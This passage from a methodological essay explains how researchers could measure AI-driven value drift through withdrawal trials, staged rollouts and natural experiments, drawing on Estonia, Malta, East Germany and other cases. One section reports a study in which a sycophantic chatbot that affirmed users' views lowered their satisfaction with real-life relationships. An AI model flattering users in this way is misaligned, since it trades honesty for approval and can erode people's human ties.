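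Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Switching it off changed them by only 0.02 SD, which was not distinguishable from zero, even though this part of the sample was about three times as large. A researcher who had only switched the algorithm off would have concluded that it didn't affect these views.

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people new to the algorithm began following conservative activists it showed them. Users who left the algorithmic feed still followed the accounts they had found there, so switching it off did not remove its influence. AI could have similarly lasting effects. If a chatbot's advice led someone to join a political group or a church, they would still have their new friends during two weeks without the chatbot.

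However, the users had chosen their original feeds, and those who had avoided the algorithm may have been easier to influence for some other reason. Adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but unmeasured differences in personality could still contribute to it. Party identification and hostility between parties, which usually change slowly, did not shift in either direction, and basic values may change just as slowly.

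Some shifts in the chatbot experiments faded within minutes, but those in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* were still present after two weeks, the length of Zhao and colleagues' withdrawal period. Changes that build up over years of ordinary use could last longer, or they could depend on constant reinforcement and fade quickly once it stops.

Withdrawal experiments can still detect some effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 trial in which giving up Facebook reduced political polarisation. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer showed larger drops in loneliness, so at least some effects of long use may reverse quickly. However, the trial did not randomise account age, so long-standing users may simply differ from newer ones. If values change during a withdrawal, researchers can learn about the part of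 AI's influence that depends on continued use, though the change may also include effects of the withdrawal itself, such as irritation at losing a tool or a deliberate effort to see friends. AI may have changed people's values in the past even if they don't change during a withdrawal.

Longer withdrawals would help distinguish these possibilities. If the groups differ by 0.02 SD after two weeks, 0.05 after two months and 0.10 after six, the two-week result understated the effect because values revert slowly. But paying people $40 a week to go without AI for six months would cost about $1,040 each, before any payment for surveys, and few people whose jobs depend on AI would agree.

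Trials that give AI access to new users measure drift as it builds up, so they can detect even changes that would remain after people stopped using AI. They need to last long enough for values to change, preferably a year or more. Researchers could then withdraw access from a random half of the people who had received it. The first stage would show how much AI had changed their values, and the second how much of that change depended on continued use.

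### Randomising the model or version

Researchers can also give everyone AI and randomise which model or version they get. This estimates the difference between the effects of two systems, not the effect of AI compared with no AI. Recruitment is easier because nobody has to give up AI.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of GPT-4o. The study recruited 1,400 US adults and analysed data from 1,364. Three groups discussed personal problems with the model in 12 sessions over three weeks. In one group the model was sycophantic, meaning it affirmed people's views. In another it challenged them, and in the third it stayed neutral. A fourth group was assigned no AI and only answered surveys at the start and end.

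People with the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale, or 0.20 SD). They also became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. The two versions did not differ detectably in their effects on intellectual humility, time spent with others, feeling understood by other people, or rating oneself above average.

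The group without assigned AI could help to reveal any effect that the versions shared, but it is a weak baseline. Its members had no task between the surveys, while the others spent 12 sessions thinking about their problems, so any difference could come from the thinking rather than from the AI. A group that wrote about the same problems in a diary would be a better comparison. Members of the no-AI group could presumably also use their own chatbots.

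*DeliberationBench* (2026) describes a more complete design for measuring influence on policy attitudes. It pairs each of six models with each of 12 topics and assigns people either to discuss their topic with the model or to a control condition. Researchers can therefore use the same experiment to compare the models with each other and each model with its control.

Researchers can also randomise what people use AI for. In a 28-day trial with OpenAI, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them a type of topic and either text or one of two voices. Nearly half already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, so for them the trial changed the amount and kind of use.

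Before and after, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could pick both AI and humans. The share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Since everyone used ChatGPT, these are only before-and-after changes. The differences between topics are better evidence:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
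|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points in the personal group and fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group, a difference of 12.8 points. This suggests that personal conversations with AI make people more willing to have them.

Dropout is also a problem. Shi and colleagues analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because the others had missed surveys or daily tasks. At the start, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were about the same size, chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. The gap may have arisen because different kinds of people dropped out of different groups. The analysis adjusts for starting preferences, which reduces this problem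 but may not remove it.

People's preferences about whom to confide in are only loosely related to what they consider important or right. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) came a little closer to measuring values by asking whether it is acceptable to seek advice, care or friendship from AI. This Google DeepMind study analysed data from 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The chatbot remembered earlier sessions for one group, had a summary of each person's answers to a long questionnaire for another, and had no personal information for the third.

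Acceptance of all these uses rose across the whole sample, but people with either personalised version ended up less accepting of AI advice than people with the plain one. Someone who looked only at the comparison between versions could conclude that acceptance had fallen. There was also no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the overall rise came from the chatbot.

Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants to rate Schwartz's values and answer questions about moral foundations, but only when they joined. Asking again on the fifth day would have measured change directly, though very early.

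Companies could run much longer comparisons by keeping a holdout group, a small random share of users who don't receive a new feature. If a company withheld chatbot memory from 1% of its users for two years and surveyed them and a sample of other users about their values, it could estimate the long-term effect of memory without paying anyone to change their habits. This would not measure the effect of AI as a whole, and people in the holdout group could get the feature from a competitor. The studies by Shi and colleagues and by Akbulut and colleagues used recruited, paid participants instead of a holdout group.

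### Checking for AI use outside the trial

Even with randomisation, participants in all these trials may use AI that the researchers didn't assign. If people in a no-AI group talk to chatbots at home, the two groups' exposure becomes more similar and the estimated effect shrinks.

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether outside use could explain their results. Before the first session, they asked participants how often they used chatbots, from never to daily. They then reran their statistical models on the same participants with this answer included. Of 71 estimates across 16 outcomes, four crossed a conventional significance threshold. No effect of personalisation crossed the 5% threshold in either direction.

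Adjusting for participants' AI use at the start of the trial is a useful but limited check. Random assignment should already have spread heavy users evenly across the groups, so the adjustment mainly corrects for chance imbalances. It also misses changes in use during the trial. Someone who enjoys a chatbot in the study may start using one at home, and someone asked to give up ChatGPT may switch to another assistant.

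Researchers need to measure participants' outside AI use throughout the trial, with usage logs where possible, and report it separately for each group. They shouldn't adjust for this use as they would for a baseline characteristic, because the assignment may have caused it. If being in the AI group leads people to use more AI at home, and that use changes their values, adjusting for it would remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure. The intention-to-treat estimate preserves the random comparison, and the measured gap in use shows how much the groups' exposure actually differed.

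## Staging a rollout across schools, workplaces or regions

Some of AI's influence reaches a whole group at once. When a school adopts a chatbot, teachers may rewrite the homework, and pupils who never open the chatbot still do that homework and talk to classmates who use it. A lottery that gave half of a class access would miss much of this influence, because it reaches both halves. A lottery among whole schools, workplaces or regions captures it by measuring the effect of bringing AI into a group, which includes both the members' own use and the changes around them.

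Randomising whole groups can also be more practical, since a teacher can't easily teach two versions of the same lesson. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a trial in Sierra Leone in which Google's LearnLM Team randomised 48 maths classrooms with 1,763 students. For eight weeks, some classrooms used the Gemini chatbot's Guided Learning feature in half of their weekly lessons, while the others kept their standard teaching.

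### A stepped-wedge timetable

A government or company that plans to give everyone AI may refuse to withhold it from half its schools or offices, but it may agree to start them at different times, in an order chosen by lottery. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge design.

They first survey everyone's values and AI use, preferably before anyone knows the order and can prepare for it. Then they draw lots to divide the groups into waves. Each wave gets AI on its own date, and at every survey the researchers question all the waves, including those still waiting. With 90 schools in three waves of 30 and a survey once a year, the timetable looks like this:

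| | Baseline | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | Waiting | 1 year of AI | 2 years of AI | 3 years of AI |
| Wave 2 | Waiting | Waiting | 1 year of AI | 2 years of AI |
| Wave 3 | Waiting | Waiting | Waiting | 1 year of AI |

After one year, researchers can compare wave 1 with the 60 schools still waiting for AI. After two years, only wave 3 is still waiting, and researchers can compare it with wave 1 to estimate the effect of two years of AI and with wave 2 to estimate the effect of one year. Because a lottery set the order, they don't need to assume parallel trends for these comparisons.

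Three years after the rollout begins, every school has AI. Wave 1 has had it for two years longer than wave 3, so a difference between them can still show the effect of those two extra years. But no schools without AI remain for comparison, so the full effect of three years can't be measured.

Survey timing matters most if AI's effect levels off. Suppose AI raises a value score by 2 points a year for three years and then stops. Five years after the baseline, even wave 3, the last to get AI, has had it for three years. Scores have then risen by 6 points in every wave, so a survey that year would find no difference between them.

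A staged rollout can measure effects only over about as long as the last wave waits for access to the AI. Value drift may take years, so a wait of one school term is of little use. Researchers can ask for a longer wait, or for a small random share of groups to stay out until the study ends. They also have to follow people who leave. A pupil who is 16 at the baseline may have left school before wave 3 gets access, and a survey of whoever attends the school that year would measure different people.

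Staff who change jobs cause a similar problem in workplaces. An employee who moves from a department still waiting for AI to one that has it should stay in the original group for the main analysis, as in any intention-to-treat comparison.

### When earlier entrants serve as controls

The usual way to analyse a staged rollout was, for a long time, a two-way fixed-effects regression. It gives each group its own starting level, gives each date a change common to all groups, and uses a single number, β, for the effect of AI:

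score = group's level + date's change + β × (1 if the group has AI, 0 if not) + error

This looks like difference-in-differences with more groups and dates, and with one start date it is. With several start dates it can go badly wrong. Suppose there are equal numbers of early and late schools. Scores rise by 1 point a year anyway, and AI adds 2 points for each year of use. The early schools get AI straight after the baseline and the late schools a year later:

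| | Baseline | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early schools | 50 | 53 | 56 |
| Late schools | 50 | 51 | 54 |

In the first year, the early schools start using AI and the late ones wait. The comparison gives the right answer:

(53 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 2 points

In the second year, the late schools start using AI. The early schools' status doesn't change, because they had AI already, so the regression uses them as the control group:

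(54 − 51) − (56 − 53) = 0 points

But 2 of the 3 points that the early schools gained that year came from their second year of AI. The regression subtracts those points from the late schools' gain as if they were ordinary drift. In this example β is the average of the two comparisons, 1 point, although AI had by then added 4 points to the early schools' scores and 2 to the late schools'. If the second year of AI had added 4 points instead of 2, the second comparison would have been −2 and β would have been zero.

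Randomising the order does not prevent this error. Without AI, the early and late schools would have changed in the same way, but the early schools already had AI, and its effect on them was still growing. The regression avoids the error if the whole effect appears at once and then stays constant. A new tool may immediately cut the time a task takes by a constant amount, but values seem more likely to shift gradually.

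In their review, Roth and colleagues describe newer estimators that avoid the bad comparisons. These estimate a separate effect for each wave at each date, using only groups that AI has not yet reached as controls. Researchers then average the estimates with explicitly chosen weights, for instance to get one figure for a year of exposure and another for two years. With the numbers above, the first-year comparison gives an estimate of 2 points. There is no estimate for the second year because no school was still waiting for AI.

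That gap is a problem for anyone who wanted a two-year result, but the simple regression only hides it without filling it. The newer estimators also tend to be less precise towards the end of a rollout, when one small wave may be the only comparison group left, which is a reason to make the last wave large.

### How many groups a trial needs

A trial that randomises individuals into two equal arms and surveys them once at the end needs roughly

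people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the effect in SD. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For an effect of 0.1 SD, this comes to 15.68 ÷ 0.01, or about 1,570 people per arm.

Randomising groups takes more people. Pupils at one school share teachers, neighbourhoods and friends, so 100 pupils from one school tell researchers less than 100 pupils from 100 schools. The intra-group correlation, ρ, measures how much less. It is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between groups and not within them. With m people surveyed in each group, the required number grows by a factor of

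1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If each group, such as a school, has 100 people and differences between groups account for 2% of the variation (ρ = 0.02), the required sample size grows by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. The trial then needs about 4,700 people per arm, or 47 groups.

Surveying more people in each group helps less and less. With ρ still at 0.02 and an effect of 0.1 SD:

| People surveyed per group | People per arm | Groups per arm |
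|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,320 | 93 |
| 100 | 4,700 | 47 |
| 400 | 14,100 | 36 |
| 1,600 | 51,800 | 33 |

The trial needs at least 32 groups per arm, however large the groups are, so regions are a poor unit for detecting small effects. Estonia has 15 counties, and a lottery among them could not reliably detect an effect much below 0.2 SD at this correlation, even if every resident answered. Large regions may be more alike than schools are, which would lower ρ and make considerably smaller effects detectable, but researchers should estimate ρ from earlier surveys before relying on this.

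Existing trials of AI in education are too small for this purpose. The Sierra Leone trial, with 1,423 students in its final analysis, would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in values of about 0.19 SD, assuming an even split of classrooms and again a ρ of 0.02. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a class-level effect on exam scores of 0.26 SD, with a standard error of 0.12. The smallest effect that such a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84), or about 0.34 SD. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD with the same probability would require roughly eleven times as many classes. Values may differ less between classes than exam scores do, so a values study might need fewer, but probably still far more than this trial had.

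Baseline surveys reduce the number of people a trial needs. If people's first and last scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves the number needed in an individually randomised trial. Adjustment also helps in trials that randomise whole groups, by an amount that depends on how stable each group's average is. A stepped-wedge trial can reduce the number further because each group can be compared with itself before and after the rollout reaches it, but the saving depends on the number of waves and surveys. Researchers should estimate the saving before they recruit anyone, by simulating the planned timetable with an effect that grows over time.

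### Estonia's AI Leap

Estonia's AI Leap (TI-Hüpe) is a national programme that gives schools AI tools and training. It had most of what a stepped-wedge trial requires: a single organiser, many schools, staged entry and a research team.

President Alar Karis announced the programme in February 2025. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for public servants, upper secondary teachers received premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from that August. Students had to wait until the law changed in December. From late January 2026, students in grades 10 and 11 could use ITI, a learning app built on ChatGPT that tends to ask questions where the ordinary chatbot would give an answer.

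Slides from TI-Hüpe (2026) set out three yearly phases:

| School year | Who enters | What the study is due to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 154 of 156 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students | Launch |
| 2026/27 | New tenth-graders and vocational schools, with 38,000 students, and teachers in basic schools | Interim results and a second cycle |
| 2027/28 | No new group; tested practices become part of the national system | Results of the impact study |

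Estonia staged its rollout by type of school rather than by lottery, and all the schools in the first phase started together. Apolitical explains that Estonia chose national coverage from the first day so that access wouldn't depend on which school a student attended. Jan Willemson objects to this in *tehisaru ja hariduse vastamata küsimused*, asking why an experiment on people had to begin with tens of thousands of students at once. Starting a random half of the schools a year later would have partly met that objection and created a comparison population.

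In October 2025 the study's leader, Jaan Aru of the University of Tartu, told a commission of the Estonian Academy of Sciences that the ideal study would randomly assign schools to experimental and control groups. According to the minutes (Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia, 2025), he considered this impossible for political and ethical reasons. He proposed instead to follow students' learning results over a school year and to use machine learning to look for changes in motivation, reflection and similar traits in their conversations with the app.

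OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) and Apolitical nevertheless both describe a randomised controlled trial with the University of Tartu and Stanford University, though neither specifies the trial's arms. The trial almost certainly doesn't randomise which schools have the app, since Aru had ruled that out and the app then opened to students nationwide within the same few months. It may randomise students to different versions of the app or different ways of using it, in which case it can't show the app's effect compared with no app.

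The size of the study is also unclear. OpenAI gives a figure of nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18, while the programme's head, Ivo Visak, gives just over 9,000 in *enne pärisaru ja siis tehisaru*. The larger figure may count everyone with access, and the smaller one only those who take part in the research. Visak expects the first substantial answers at the end of 2026.

The outcomes are mostly about learning. OpenAI lists motivation, engagement, persistence, recall and metacognition (how well students plan and monitor their own studying). Apolitical adds standardised tests, learning strategies and self-regulation. None of these measures values. A student may become more persistent with maths problems without caring more about achievement or less about tradition.

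Some of the measurement also depends on the app. Chat logs exist only for students who chat, and OpenAI describes delivering its standardised questionnaires through ChatGPT. A comparison population without the app would need the same questions in another format, and researchers would have to check that the format doesn't change people's answers.

Estonia had enough schools for a good trial. With 154 schools, about 128 students in each and a ρ of 0.02, a lottery that gave half the schools the app would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.075 SD between the two groups. But low take-up would have made an effect harder to detect. According to TI-Hüpe's figures for May 2026, 19,674 students had received an invitation, 12,417 had opened an account and 5,705, or 29% of those invited, had used the app that month. If the app affected only these users, it would have to shift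 their values by about 0.26 SD to produce a difference of 0.075 SD across whole schools.

Comparing users with non-users inside the schools would not solve this, because students with different attitudes to AI probably had different values to begin with. In ERR News' *Students say our model is annoying but full of potential*, Visak describes some students who have decided against AI, others who use whatever makes schoolwork easier, and others who use AI with care to understand their subjects.

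A lottery among schools would have measured what a school programme with a guided app adds to, or displaces from, the AI use that students had taken up by themselves. It would not have compared AI with no AI, because most students were already using it. Margit Sutrop's *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* cites a study from early 2024 in which 90% of upper secondary students had already used AI for schoolwork. Ordinary chatbots are still easily available, and Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* reports that some students prefer them because they give the answer at once. The trial would still have been useful, since an app that patiently guides students and a chatbot that simply gives them answers might have different effects on how much young people value effort or independence.

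Two groups of students without the app could have served as makeshift comparisons in spring 2026. One was the twelfth-graders, whom the first phase left out. The youngest of them were nearly the same age as the oldest eleventh-graders. However, twelfth-graders were about to sit final exams and leave school, and they had the same AI-equipped teachers. The other group was students at vocational schools, which joined only in the next school year. These students were preparing for different jobs, and their values may well have been changing differently. To judge that, researchers would need values surveys from both kinds of school covering several years before 2025.

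To detect value drift, AI Leap would first need a values questionnaire and a baseline from before the teachers got their tools. By November and December 2025, when students were still waiting for the app, 66% of the teachers in TI-Hüpe's survey had already changed their homework because of AI. A baseline taken in January 2026 would have missed any effects of those changes. *Student engagement with AI tools in learning* (2025) reports a 2024 national survey of 15,631 students, so a baseline of the necessary size was feasible, but that survey covered AI use rather than values.

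The programme would also need to record students' use of all AI services, survey them after they leave school, and choose some groups by lot to start late. The second phase offered another opportunity to randomise starting dates. ERR's *TI-hüpe jõuab algaval õppeaastal kutsekoolidesse* quotes Visak saying that every vocational school wanted to join, so a lottery could have set their starting dates without forcing AI on any of them. If the app later reaches pupils in basic schools, the programme could stagger their entry. Fewer of these pupils may have a long history with chatbots, although one headteacher told ERR that most of them probably already use AI.

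The questionnaire should cover subjects that students themselves raise. Kuulutaja reports that in discussions with AI Leap, young people wondered whether their creativity has any worth when AI seems to do many things better. The discussions also touched on whether students still turn to teachers and each other for help. Schwartz's questionnaire covers independence and care for others in general terms, but researchers would probably have to write new questions about the worth of making something oneself.

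### Malta's offer of ChatGPT Plus

Malta's 2026 programme offered ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's paid subscription, to people who first completed a course. This requirement may be sensible education policy, but it makes the recipients a self-selected group.

People who finish the course have heard of the offer, want the subscription, and have the time and confidence to study for it. They may already value achievement or novelty more than their neighbours do, and their values may be changing faster. If they come to value personal ambition more over the next two years and other people do not, the subscription may have caused the difference, or it may only have attracted people whose values were already changing in that direction.

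The course could also change people's views on AI, work or privacy before they open the paid version, so even a sound comparison of people who finished the course with everyone else would measure the effect of the course and the subscription combined. Many people who didn't take part could still use the free version of ChatGPT or another company's chatbot.

Random invitation dates would have removed the selection bias. If the government had drawn lots to invite some residents in the first month and others a year later, the second group would have been the comparison population for that year. This is the encouragement design from the trials of individuals, applied to a whole country. The compliers would be the people who took the course and the subscription because they were invited.

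Malta would not have needed to randomise whole towns or schools, so grouping would have increased the required sample only slightly. Low take-up would have increased it more. If a quarter of the early group finished the course and nobody in the late group could, an effect of 0.1 SD on finishers would appear as 0.025 SD across the whole group. Detecting the smaller effect would take 16 times as many people, about 25,000 per arm, which is feasible in a country of more than half a million. Couples and flatmates would talk about the course and might share an account, so it would be better to invite whole households on the same date, although this would require a somewhat larger sample.

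The programme could have separated the effect of the subscription from that of the course by holding a second lottery among people who had finished, starting some subscriptions at once and others a year later. Nearly all of these people would want the subscription, so detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would again require only about 1,570 people per arm. The result would apply to the kind of people who finish such a course, and would measure what the paid version adds to whatever AI they already use.

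Either version would need to survey people's values before the first invitation and at least once more before the late group is invited. The surveys would have to include people who ignore the offer as well as those who accept it, because a programme that surveyed only its subscribers would have no comparison population.

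## Using regional differences in access that nobody randomised

Neither Estonia nor Malta used a lottery to decide who got AI first, and few governments will. But access to a technology often differs between places for reasons that have little to do with their residents. For example, a mountain may block a signal, or a company may open in one town a year before the next. If the reasons for a difference are unrelated to the outcome researchers are studying, they call it a natural experiment and can treat it much like a lottery.

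### What makes a gap in access usable

For a study of value drift, the reason for the gap in access must be unrelated to people's values and to how those values were already changing. If a government blocks chatbots because it distrusts foreign ideas, the same distrust probably shapes its schools and newspapers. People with access must also use the technology, and people without it must have no easy way round the obstacle. The gap must last long enough for values to change, which probably means years.

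Bursztyn and Cantoni, in *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, set out four conditions for their study of television and shopping in East Germany. The regions had to be comparable, people must not have moved to get access, those who could watch had to do so, and differences in spending had to come from what people wanted rather than what local shops stocked. A study of values needs a broader version of the last condition, that nothing else affecting values differs between regions in the same way as access to AI. A valley without internet has no chatbots, but it also has no social media or streaming, so comparing it with a connected valley would measure the effect of all three together.

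The data researchers need depends on how close access is to random. If it is as good as random, they can compare the two populations in a single survey. Otherwise they need surveys from before and after the gap in access opened, and they have to assume parallel trends.

### Cable television in Indian villages

Small-scale entrepreneurs brought cable television to rural India by buying a satellite dish and charging their neighbours to connect. They set up where it was profitable, so villages with cable were richer and more densely populated. Jensen and Oster (2007), in *The Power of TV*, therefore compared changes within villages rather than differences between them.

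The study used a survey of 2,700 households in 180 areas, most of them villages. Interviewers visited in 2001, 2002 and 2003 and spoke to every woman aged 15 or over. Cable had already reached 65 of the areas by the first visit. It reached ten more by the second visit and another 11 by the third, and 94 never got it, so the results depend on the 21 villages that got cable between visits. In the villages that got it between the first two visits, the share of people who watched television at least once a week rose from 40% to 80%.

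Comparing levels would have given a misleading answer about domestic violence. Interviewers asked in which of six situations a husband is justified in beating his wife, and women in places with cable accepted more of them. Much of this came from one state, Tamil Nadu, where 78% of the sampled villages had cable and women accepted 2.99 situations on average, compared with between 0.90 and 1.9 elsewhere. When Jensen and Oster followed the same women over time, the sign reversed:

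| Measure | Sample average | Change after cable arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in which beating is acceptable (0 to 6) | 1.6 | −0.19 |
| Wants the next child to be a boy | 55% | −12 percentage points |
| Autonomy, such as a say in household decisions | set at 0 | +0.19 SD |
| Girls aged 6 to 14 enrolled in school | 68% | +3.5 percentage points |
| New children or pregnancies per woman per year | 0.14 | −0.09 |

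The effect on autonomy is about as large as the difference associated with five and a half more years of schooling, although the villages had had cable for only six or seven months on average. Such a large change in so short a time could mean that something else was changing these villages. Jensen and Oster checked for this in the villages that got cable last and found almost no change in attitudes in the year before it arrived. This is reassuring, but the check covers only one year and 11 villages.

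Women may also have learned from television which answers an educated interviewer would like to hear. The figures on schooling and births help here, since births are harder to misreport than opinions. But parents could send girls to school because television taught them that schooling pays, without changing their views about women.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis with the original data and code and mostly got the same results. But they found that Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the six questions about beating. It was supposed to be about a wife whose family fails to provide money or jewellery. After an alleged dowry murder in the news, interviewers had instead asked about a wife who misuses household money or spends it on herself. Without this question, the fall in the number of situations in which women accepted beating shrank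 from 0.161 to 0.107 and was only marginally significant. (The starting figure differs from the one in the table because the replication used the specification from the later, published version.) The share of women who rejected beating in every situation did not change.

The economist Berk Özler sharply criticised an earlier version of the replication in the World Bank's *How scientific are scientific replications?* He objected that the replicators had dropped the question with the strongest result and had run 54 tests on subgroups without correcting for the number of tests. Jensen and Oster replied that only one of 18 ways of building the index made the effect insignificant.

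The original study's result on the index holds up fairly well. The index counts situations, so removing a question that contributed 0.054 to the fall necessarily reduces the fall by 0.054. This weakens the result but doesn't make the other answers less believable.

The difference between educated and uneducated women is a more serious qualification. In the published replication, the number of situations in which women considered beating acceptable fell by 0.32 among those with some education and by only about 0.06 among those with none, who made up 54% of the sample. This difference and the corresponding one for autonomy are each about 2.7 times their standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation if these were the only comparisons. Uneducated women also watched less television even where cable was available, which may be why they changed less. Whatever the reason, a village's average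 can hide a majority whose attitudes barely changed.

Iversen and Palmer-Jones also calculated that 21 changing villages give the study too little power to detect modest effects reliably. A study of AI that relied on a similar number of towns would have the same weakness.

### West German television in East Germany

East Germany provides a better natural experiment. From the 1950s until reunification in 1990, most East Germans could pick up West German television from transmitters along the border and in West Berlin. About a tenth could not, because they lived too far away or behind hills. The largest such area, which other East Germans called the "valley of the clueless", was around Dresden.

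This gap lasted for decades. Bursztyn and Cantoni cite a survey from the late 1980s in which 68% of respondents in the Dresden district never watched Western channels, compared with under 2% in the Cottbus district. Few people could have moved to get better reception, because housing was scarce and East Germans changed address about once in forty years.

People around Dresden also had television sets but could watch only East German channels, so the comparison is between two kinds of television. This is like comparing two chatbots.

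Hyll and Schneider (2013), in *Der Einfluss des Fernsehkonsums auf unsere Präferenzen*, studied how Western television affected material aspirations, using a survey of 3,564 mostly young East Germans from the winter of 1988–89. They estimated that watching it daily instead of never raised the chance of expressing high consumption aspirations, such as wanting a house or an expensive car, from 9% to 14%. In surveys from the early 1970s, when fewer people watched Western channels, they found no regional difference in the incomes people aspired to. Income aspirations are only a related measure, but this finding makes it less likely that a long-standing peculiarity of Dresden explains the later result.

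Using the same survey, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) found in *Opium for the Masses* that Western television raised agreement with three pro-regime statements by 0.15 to 0.22 points on a four-point scale, although scholars had widely assumed that it undermined the communist government. They first compared viewers with non-viewers, who hardly differed in their support for the regime. But people chose whether to watch, and those who disliked the regime may have been keener to do so. Kern and Hainmueller therefore obtained their estimate by comparing Dresden with the other districts and dividing the difference in support by the difference in viewing, the same calculation as for people whom a lottery encourages to use AI.

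They explain this by suggesting that East Germans watched mainly for entertainment, which made life under the regime more bearable. In support, they found that viewing raised satisfaction with leisure options by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern later found no evidence that West German television played an important role in mobilising the 1989 protests. A study of AI should likewise measure values that nobody expects chatbots to change, and allow for effects opposite to the chatbot's apparent message.

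Both findings come from one survey in which a single district, Dresden, had no reception. If its people were unusual in some other way, data on individuals could not separate that difference from the effect of television. Kern and Hainmueller show that Dresden was ordinary on two dozen social and economic measures and in the state elections of 1946, which is about as much as they could do to address this problem.

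Bursztyn and Cantoni tracked the effects after reunification, when everyone could get the same channels. In 1993, people in areas that had received Western television spent 1.5% more on a type of product for each additional minute per day that it had been advertised on Western television in the 1980s. Their total spending was no higher. By 1998 the difference had disappeared, either because the old advertisements had lost their influence or because people around Dresden had caught up. Researchers who start measuring values only after a gap in AI access has closed could face the same ambiguity.

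In the newest of these studies, *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany*, Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka (2026) counted newspaper reports of murder, attempted murder and arson against foreigners between January 1991 and June 1993. The 25 counties that had lacked Western TV reception had 3.09 such crimes per 100,000 residents, compared with 1.52 in the other 190. After adjusting for unemployment, population density, the share of foreigners and distance from the West German border, they estimate that access had reduced the rate by 1.9 per 100,000.

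That is more than the average rate across all 215 counties, which was 1.7. The estimate is also very uncertain, since the standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.1 to 3.7 fewer crimes and the whole sample contains only 236 incidents. West German channels showed more about foreign countries, which might have made viewers less hostile to foreigners. But very few people commit arson or murder, so the crime rate is a poor measure of what most people in a county valued.

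The counties without reception also differed in ways that television can't explain. In 1932, 37.0% of their voters chose the Nazi party, compared with 33.5% elsewhere. They were also 94 kilometres further from the West by road on average, and had higher unemployment in 1992. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka report that their result survives further checks, including one that adjusts for the Nazi vote. Earlier work by Bursztyn and Cantoni found no significant differences between the two parts of the country, but it compared only 14 districts, three of them without full reception, and in a sample that small even quite large differences can fail to reach statistical significance.

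### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004, then at other colleges in stages, and to the general public in September 2006. At first it admitted only people with an email address from a participating college, so others could not easily join.

In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the dates when Facebook opened at each college with a large health survey of students. They found that Facebook's arrival at a college worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect that earlier research attributes to losing a job.

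The main criticism is that Facebook did not choose its colleges at random. The early colleges were larger and more selective, and their students came from richer families and already reported worse mental health. These differences would bias the estimate only if they were changing for reasons other than Facebook, for example because pressure on students was growing faster at selective colleges than at others. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found no sign that the groups were diverging before Facebook arrived, which makes such bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

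The study did not measure values, and the roughly two years and seven months between the first college's access and everyone's would have been a short time in which to detect changes in them. ChatGPT's launch gave researchers even less variation in access to study, because OpenAI opened it to most of the world at once in November 2022. Gaps in access to AI have come mostly from governments that blocked it and companies that did not offer it in some places.

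### Italy's four-week ban

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing privacy and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April. The ban was close to an ideal cause of a gap in access, because it was sudden and its timing had no obvious connection with how Italians' values were changing.

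David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky published the first estimate within weeks, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and data from Tor, a network that hides a user's location, also showed a rise in the use of tools to bypass the block.

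Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users. They found that less experienced Italian developers briefly produced more code, and better code, after the ban, while experienced developers became less productive at routine tasks. The early figure of 50% is therefore a poor guide to how losing ChatGPT affected developers in general.

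Neither paper measured values, and a values survey would probably have found nothing. Suppose that using ChatGPT raises a person's score on some value by 2 points a year, and that every Italian used it until the ban and nobody did during it. Four weeks without it would then make a difference of

2 × 4 ÷ 52 ≈ 0.15 points

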